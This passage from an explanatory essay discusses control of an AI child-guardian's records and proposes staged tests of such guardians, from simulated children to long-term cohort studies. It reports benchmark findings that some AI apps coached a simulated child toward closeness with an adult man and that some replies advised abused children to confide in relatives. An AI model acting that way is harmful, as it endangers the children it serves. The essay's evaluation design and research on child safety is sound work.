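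General comments guide governments and do not directly bind companies or parents. The United States, where OpenAI and Gaggle are based, is also the only UN member that hasn't ratified the treaty, so for American families these principles are good advice but have little legal force.

### Who may keep, read and delete the record?

Control of the record involves three separate powers, and one person needn't hold them all. OpenAI separates two of them, reading and deleting. If a parent turns off ChatGPT's Health feature, OpenAI deletes the health data synced to the teenager's account, even though the parent could never read it. This arrangement protects the teenager's privacy, but giving parents a general power to delete records would be risky, because an abusive parent could use it to destroy evidence.

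The company has a fourth power, to use the record for its own purposes. OpenAI may train its models on teenagers' conversations unless the family opts out. According to the institute, a later request to delete them affects only future training, not what a model has already learned. A guardian's record should be excluded from training by default, because a four-year-old can't agree to this use of it, and by the time she is old enough to object, a model may already have learned from it.

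Any record can also leak. When reporters asked Vancouver's schools for information about Gaggle, the district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents that still had names on them and weren't protected by a password. A guardian's record would hold far more about each child. The surest protection is to store less. A note of the skills the girl has shown is enough to record that she crosses roads well, so the guardian can discard the video of each crossing.

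Parents will have to manage a young child's record for her. From about eight, she could see whatever they see. By thirteen, she should be able to read her own record and delete ordinary entries, while her parents get emergency alerts and a summary of her skills. If she asks to delete something soon after a crisis, the guardian should keep the entry until a trained person has looked at it, and tell her that it is doing so. These ages are a judgment, and a child's maturity should matter more than her age.

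When ChatGPT users turn 18, they keep their teenage account more or less as it is, after about a week's notice from OpenAI. That is tolerable for a few years of homework questions, but much less so when an AI guardian has recorded 14 years of a child's life under choices her parents made.

When the child turns 18, the guardian should stop adding to the record and ask her what she wants to do with it. She could keep it, take a copy and leave, or delete some or all of it. She should also be able to see every alert it sent about her and who received it. Her father might like to have the record of her first word, and she can give it to him, but he shouldn't be able to read the rest without her permission.

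If she never answers, keeping the record leaves a detailed account of her childhood with a company she didn't choose. But if she grew up in foster care, it may be the only continuous record she has, and deleting it could destroy that. The company could lock the record for a few years so that only she can open it, remind her several times, and then delete it.

The guardian also records other people. It may have picked up a friend telling the child a secret, or her father losing his temper in the kitchen. They never agreed to a permanent record, and a court might order the company to hand it over in a custody dispute. Deleting other people's words after a few days would protect them but would also erase some evidence of abuse, so the guardian would need to keep anything that suggests a child is in danger.

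## How could an AI guardian be tested?

Nobody has tested the rules suggested so far for when an AI guardian should step in and what it should tell parents. Researchers could test them in stages, starting with simulated children and ending with studies that follow real children for years. The most informative stage would be to take the guardian away from children who are used to it and see how they manage compared with children who never had one.

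The main difficulty is that it takes about eighteen years to see whether a guardian has helped a child grow into a capable adult, but the product changes within months. If its maker released a new version every four months, a girl who got her guardian at four would have used about 42 versions by eighteen. Amy Orben of the University of Cambridge and Nathan Matias of Cornell University made the same complaint in *Science* about technology research in general. Products change daily or weekly and adapt to each user, so a study can be out of date before it is finished.

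Developers would therefore have to repeat short tests after every update. Long-term studies should test a rule that can still apply when the AI is updated, such as reducing help as the child's skill grows.

### What researchers have evaluated so far

In their October 2026 review of research since 2019, Saha and colleagues matched 36 risks with 52 protective measures, producing 80 pairs of a risk and a measure meant to reduce it. The measure was only a proposal in 40 pairs, had been built but not evaluated in 25, and had been evaluated in 14 (18%). By the review's main count, five risks had no measure at all, though Saha and colleagues name only one in the text, the reuse of children's data for other purposes.

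No study carried out the evaluations a guardian most needs. None followed children for long, and none tested a safeguard after users had had time to find ways round it. Some educational tools gave hints first or withdrew help once pupils showed they understood, but nobody measured whether pupils relied on AI less over time. In one study, step-by-step writing help made weaker pupils rely on the AI more, apparently because the feedback was too long for them to process in a short lesson.

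Saha and colleagues searched only eight computing venues, so they would have missed trials in education or psychology journals. Of their 100 papers, 71 came from a single conference. Still, none of the AI trials described earlier compared fading help with constant help either.

The review also shows the problem with testing on the wrong people. Software for detecting sexual risk that was trained on conversations with adults posing as minors did poorly on young people's real private messages.

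### A sequence of six tests

| Test | Time needed | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated children | Days | The guardian's replies and alerts | The child isn't real |
| Persistence experiments | About an hour per child | How long a child keeps trying after help | The effect may be gone the next day |
| Randomised moments | Weeks | What a child does just after each kind of help | Misses slow losses |
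| Withdrawal | Weeks, after months of use | What a child can do alone | Can upset or endanger a child |
| School trials | One to three years | Skill, mood, friendships | Too small to detect rare harms |
| Long-term cohorts | Ten years or more | How children turn out | Families choose who gets a guardian |

The first test involves no real children, and each later test involves them for longer than the one before. A guardian should therefore have to pass each test before moving on to the next.

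### Conversations with simulated children

Developers can have one AI model play a child while a second model grades the guardian's replies. This lets them test situations that no researcher could ethically create for a real child, and run a very large number of tests. To be 95% sure that a guardian mishandles fewer than 1 in 10,000 crises, they would need it to handle about 30,000 in a row without a failure.

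*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) describes 100 scenarios in which a model plays a child aged 7 to 11 and asks five questions in a row. Telling the tested models the child's age improved their answers a good deal, but weaker models' answers still got worse during the conversation, by up to 0.96 points on a five-point scale. They mostly became less supportive or turned into bare refusals, and harmful content didn't generally increase.

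In a separate test with single questions, Arif and colleagues looked at 65 replies to children whom a parent or relative might be harming. About a quarter of the replies recommended talking to a parent or relative without any caution, and fewer than a third clearly suggested an adult outside the situation. A guardian that replied this way could send a child back to her abuser.

Other tests use the same products that families use. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* reports that 47% of 1,144 conversations between a simulated child and 11 popular apps failed. Seven of the apps coached the child on getting closer to a man in his twenties. Eight had no real way to report abuse to an authority that could act. KORA also checked each app's sign-up, settings and other visible features, and these looked safer than the conversations did, so inspecting a guardian's parental controls would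 not be enough to test it.

If KORA divided the conversations evenly, each app had 104, so chance alone could move an app's failure rate by about 10 percentage points either way. The overall result is more reliable. *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* (Herlin), which reports an earlier KORA test, also found that the average model failed in nearly half of the scenarios. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of testing to dangers that build up gradually, including replies that deepen a child's emotional dependence.

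But it is unclear how closely simulated children resemble real ones. Three people rated 100 of the simulated messages in Arif's study and judged 70% to be clearly child-like. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*, Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) simulated children of different ages by adjusting their vocabulary, message length and unpredictability. The four AI models they tested scored about 10% lower on safety with simulated children aged 6 to 8 than with those aged 9 to 11. Murali and colleagues claim only that their simulated children are plausible, and they note that there is no large collection of real conversations between children and AI to check them against.

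AI models told to answer like children can still score much higher than real children. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared AI models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 on a reading test. The pupils got about 69% of the questions right. Six models told to answer like a typical fifth-grader, who might make mistakes, got between 96% and 98.5%. More capable models were generally less realistic. Limiting how much of the text a model could retain made the results more like the pupils'.

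Conversations about danger differ from reading tests, but the same problem could easily arise in them. A simulated nine-year-old may understand a warning that would confuse a real child, which would make the guardian look better than it is. Simulated children may also be too calm. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) cites interviews in which teachers who had tutored simulated students described them as too fluent and emotionally unresponsive.

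These conversations are also far too short to test a guardian with a long memory. In *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices*, Gupta and Hsu (2026) used simulated users to test a children's toy that remembers past conversations, but did not simulate the passage of time. Testers could simulate it by giving a guardian an invented eight-year record of a child. They could then check whether the guardian still treats a confident twelve-year-old as the timid four-year-old in its early notes, and whether it detects that she has skipped meals for six weeks.

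An AI guardian that fails tests with simulated children isn't ready for real ones. Passing those tests is much weaker evidence that it is ready, because simulated children can't lose skills or friendships.

### How long does a child keep trying?

The first test with real children could take about an hour. Leonard's experiment, in which adults took over a child's puzzle, is a good model. According to Teachers College, Columbia University's *Your child may persist less if you take over difficult tasks*, it involved 96 children aged four and five in three groups. In one group, the adult let the child try each hard puzzle for 10 seconds and then took over. In another, the adult taught the child with hints and instructions, and a third group got no puzzles. All the children then got a wooden box that was impossible to open, to test how long they would persist.

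Researchers could test a guardian by repeating the puzzle experiment with an AI in the adult's place. The AI would solve the puzzle for one group of children and ask a second group guiding questions, while a third group worked alone. Adding a group with a human helper would show whether children are less discouraged when a machine takes over than when a person does. This is one of the main uncertainties in applying the research on parents to AI guardians.

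Giving up on the impossible box is eventually sensible, so researchers should add a task that a child can solve with a few more minutes of effort. They should also test the children's skill before any help begins and apply the same exclusion rule to every group. Liu and colleagues did this in their reading experiment, where they dropped only people who failed an attention check or a problem set at the start, leaving 85 people with AI and 83 without.

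Researchers should then test the children again the next morning. If the children try as hard as usual, the earlier loss of persistence matters much less, though a guardian that caused it several times a day could still do harm.

### Randomising single moments

In a *micro-randomised trial*, researchers repeatedly choose at random whether or how to help the same person. *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support* gives the example of a daily reminder to take medication. With one random choice a day, each person provides more than 100 comparisons in four months.

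For the nine-year-old with the smartwatch, each unfamiliar corner could be one of these moments. The watch would choose at random whether to say "left", ask her what she remembers, or stay quiet, and then record whether she took the correct turn. It should never choose at random when she is in serious danger.

This design needs few children because it compares each child with herself many times. In *A pilot effectiveness study of a just-in-time micro-randomized controlled trial*, Phillips, Bourke and colleagues (2026) sent seven text messages a day for two weeks to 25 Canadian parents of three- and four-year-olds. Each message had a 50% chance of leading to a suggestion for active play, and motion sensors recorded the child's movement over the following hour. The researchers had calculated that 20 families would give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.2. The suggestions made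 no measurable difference to how much the children moved (*d* between −0.05 and 0.03). A guardian's developers could use the same method to find and remove prompts that have no effect.

Its weakness, as *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* points out, is that it measures immediate effects rather than effects years later. This could give the wrong answer about a guardian. The girl will almost always turn left when the watch says "left", so directions would score better than questions. The chess learners with a help button also played better at first.

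A better design would randomise whole skills or routes. For a month, the watch could direct her to the library and let her find her own way to the swimming pool, with the guided route chosen at random. She would then walk both routes without the watch. Some of what she learned on the way to the pool might help her find the library, which would make the effect of the watch's directions look smaller than it is.

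### Taking the guardian away

Every longer study should include such a *withdrawal test*. Researchers would randomly choose which children get a guardian, let them use it for six months and then take it away. Both groups would then do the same tasks alone, such as finding their way home while an adult follows at a distance, crossing a virtual street, solving fraction problems and dealing with a staged message from a stranger.

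The researchers should test the children on their first day without the guardian, after a week and after a month. If a girl gets lost on the first day but does as well as the others a month later, she was mainly out of practice. If she is still behind after a month, the guardian has probably held back her skill.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that children who never had a guardian cross safely 80% of the time, and that children with one cross safely 95% of the time when it is on but only 70% when it is off. A child who has it on for 40% of her crossings would cross safely 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80% of the time, the same as a child who never had one. If she has it on more often than that, she is safer overall that year. But this calculation leaves out the years after she stops using it, when she would cross safely only 70% of the time.

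Asking families whether they like the guardian can't replace this test. The Stanford AI Lab describes an experiment in which people learned to park a simulated vehicle. Those who got personalised AI training parked better in the evaluation trials than those who got ordinary training, but rated their training less helpful. They had found it uncomfortable to practise reversing, the skill they needed.

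Researchers could also compare taking the watch away completely with leaving children a watch that gives no advice but can still call for help in an emergency. If children do well with the limited watch but badly with no watch, they have the skill but lack the confidence to use it when the watch isn't there to call for help.

Taking the guardian away can harm children, so researchers shouldn't use a real main road to test whether they can still cross one safely. Some teenagers might also miss the guardian badly, as some users of companion chatbots do. Researchers should withdraw it gradually from anyone who is strongly attached and record any distress as a finding, because it shows how dependent the child has become.

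### How many children would a school trial need?

The next test would compare a protective guardian, which helps whenever it can, with a fading one, which helps less as a child improves. Suppose researchers expect a difference of *d* = 0.2 in what children can do alone. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. They also want 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The number of children in each group is then

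*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / 0.04 ≈ 393

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

This formula assumes that each child is assigned to a group at random, independently of the others. In a school, it is better to give a whole class the same version, because friends would otherwise share answers and compare watches. But classmates have the same teacher and often similar homes, so 25 of them provide less information than 25 unrelated children. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of variation in scores that lies between classes. If it is 0.1, the trial needs 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4 times as many children, or about 1,340 per group. That means 54 classes in each group and about 2,700 children in total.

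The number of classes matters more than their size. If a fifth of the children in every class dropped out, the trial would need 57 classes per group, only three more. The trial should also include a third group with no guardian, to test whether either version is better than having none. This third group would bring the total to about 4,050 children.

Even a trial of this size could miss important effects. The lasting effect of overprotective parenting on mood may be around 0.1, and detecting an effect that small would take about 5,300 children per group.

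Serious injuries are even harder to study. At the Canadian rate mentioned earlier, about 1 child in 3,000 has a hospital stay for a playground injury each year, so researchers would expect only about one such stay a year among the 2,700 children in the two-group trial. To detect a doubling of that rate in one year, they would need roughly 70,000 children per group, even without allowing for shared classrooms. A school trial therefore can't show that a guardian prevents deaths, though it can count minor injuries.

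The company would also have to keep each version essentially unchanged throughout the trial, apart from urgent safety fixes. Otherwise the trial would compare two products that kept changing. Children might hardly use the fading version, as happened with the AI tutor in Tennessee. The main result should therefore include every child who was offered a guardian, whether or not they used it, because parents outside the trial would face the same problem.

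### Following children into adulthood

A *cohort study*, which follows the same children for years, is the only way to see how a guardian affects them at eighteen or later. But families who buy a guardian will differ from those who don't. Anxious children may be more likely to get one, just as their parents seem to protect them more, so a link between guardians and anxiety wouldn't show that guardians cause anxiety.

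*From social media to artificial intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should fix the recurring shortcomings of social media research before the expected wave of studies on children and AI. A good start would be to measure children's anxiety and skills before any child has an AI guardian.

The best cohort would come from continuing to follow the children in the school trial, because their groups would have been formed by chance rather than by their parents' choices. After the trial, families would be free to buy a guardian or stop using one, so the groups would become more alike over time. Many families would also leave the study. If 5% left each year, fewer than half would remain after 14 years.

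Researchers can get a partial answer sooner by starting with children of different ages. If they followed groups aged 4, 8 and 12 for four years, they would cover ages 4 to 16. But no child would have had a guardian throughout childhood, so researchers couldn't tell whether small losses add up over that time.

### Measuring both protection and growth

A trial that counted only injuries and crises would favour a guardian that kept children indoors. One that measured only independence would favour a guardian that let them get hurt. Researchers need outcomes of both kinds:

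| Outcome | How to measure it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | Medical and school records, per hour spent outdoors | Crediting the guardian when children simply go out less |
| Crises | Cases caught and missed, checked against school and clinic records | Counting only the alerts it sent |
| Unaided skill | Tasks done without the guardian | Using homework it helped with |
| Anxiety | The child's own account, plus an interviewer who doesn't know the child's group | Relying only on parents who wanted the guardian |
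| Friendships | Classmates' answers about who their friends are | Counting messages |
| Disclosure | What the child tells parents unasked, according to both | Including what parents learned from the guardian |

A test should measure how much children tell their parents separately from how much the parents know, because a guardian could keep parents well informed while their child stops talking to them.

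Even if the guardian had no effect on any of the six outcomes, there would be a 26% chance that at least one would reach statistical significance, assuming the outcomes were independent. Researchers should therefore name one main outcome for protection and one for growth before they start. They shouldn't combine the six into a single score, because fewer grazed knees could then hide a loss of friends.

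### What researchers owe the children

Researchers need both a parent's consent and the child's *assent*, the child's own agreement to take part. Balog and Bakken obtained both for their reading study and recorded nothing that could identify a pupil. A guardian trial can't be anonymous in that way because it has to follow each child closely.

A four-year-old's assent can't cover her whole childhood, so researchers should ask for it again at about eight, twelve and sixteen. If a small child keeps taking the watch off, researchers should treat that as a refusal. A child who wants to leave the study should be able to, even if the parents want to continue.

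Older children can help design the tests. Saha and colleagues describe studies in which young people found flaws in AI systems that complemented the researchers' findings. But some of the young people felt disgust at the material they saw, so this work needs limits.

Every group in a trial must get help in an emergency, including the group with no guardian. If a questionnaire suggests that a child in that group is suicidal, the researchers have to act. Their help would reduce the difference between the groups and make the guardian look slightly less useful, but leaving the child without help would be unacceptable. The trial also needs staff who can respond at night and at weekends.

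*Stopping rules* are conditions, fixed before a trial begins, under which researchers must pause or end it. An independent board should apply them, since the company and the researchers may both want to continue. Suppose the board expects four serious injuries in a group over a year and sees nine. Chance alone would produce nine or more only about 2% of the time, so the board should pause the trial and review each case. Some events should trigger a pause even if they happen only once, such as a guardian ignoring someone who clearly says they plan to kill themselves, or telling an abusive parent what a child has said.

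### Who gets to see the data?

The dispute over ChatGPT's missing alerts was partly about how long the test accounts had been linked to a parent's account. OpenAI's records could presumably have settled it. Outside researchers testing a guardian would need records of its version history, each alert it sent or held back, and how much each child used it. They would also need the right to publish bad results without the company's permission.

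There are good reasons not to leave this testing to companies. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how tobacco and asbestos firms hid research on their products' harms for decades, and predicts similar behaviour from technology companies. Independent research also often depends on company money. Arif and colleagues, for instance, had a grant from OpenAI, and one of the models they tested was OpenAI's. Nothing suggests that this changed their results, but a field funded mainly by the companies it studies would be hard to trust. Saha's review includes a proposal for companies to pay for safety work while an independent body controls it.

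Opening the data creates its own risk, because the data includes children's most private conversations. Researchers could work with it on a secure computer and take away only totals. For most questions, they wouldn't need to read what a child wrote.

Orben and Matias suggest letting experts or panels of affected people decide how much evidence of harm is enough to start testing remedies. To pressure companies to cooperate, these groups would lower the threshold when a company obstructs research. Orben and Matias also propose public registers where people can report harm from technology. For guardians, such a register could reveal rare failures that no school trial is large enough to detect, though it couldn't show how common they are.

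### Results that would count against a guardian

Before a trial starts, the company and the researchers should agree on what would count as failure. Otherwise it will be tempting to explain away a bad result as the fault of an old version. These results should count against a guardian:

- A month after it is withdrawn, children who used it are still less capable alone than children who never had one.
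- Children tell their parents or friends less than the comparison group does.
- Children become more anxious, or have fewer friends.
- It misses crises that parents or teachers notice.
- Injuries fall only because children go out less.

One bad result would not necessarily rule out every guardian. If the protective version left children less capable but the fading version did not, the company could sell the fading version. A slight delay in learning to find the way home might also be acceptable if a large enough study showed that the guardian greatly reduced serious accidents.

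A company should have to show that any harm from its AI guardian is smaller than a limit set in advance. A small study that finds no significant harm isn't enough. With 50 children in each group, the margin of error is about 0.4 standard deviations either way, so a harmful guardian could easily pass. With 393 children per group and a measured difference of zero, researchers could rule out an effect larger than about 0.14 standard deviations. To rule out 0.1, they would need about twice as many children.

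The simplest warning sign would appear in the company's records, without a trial. As children get older, they should need less help with things they have already practised. If most twelve-year-olds ask for directions on familiar routes as often as they did at nine, the guardian isn't teaching them to find their way, even if they and their parents like it.
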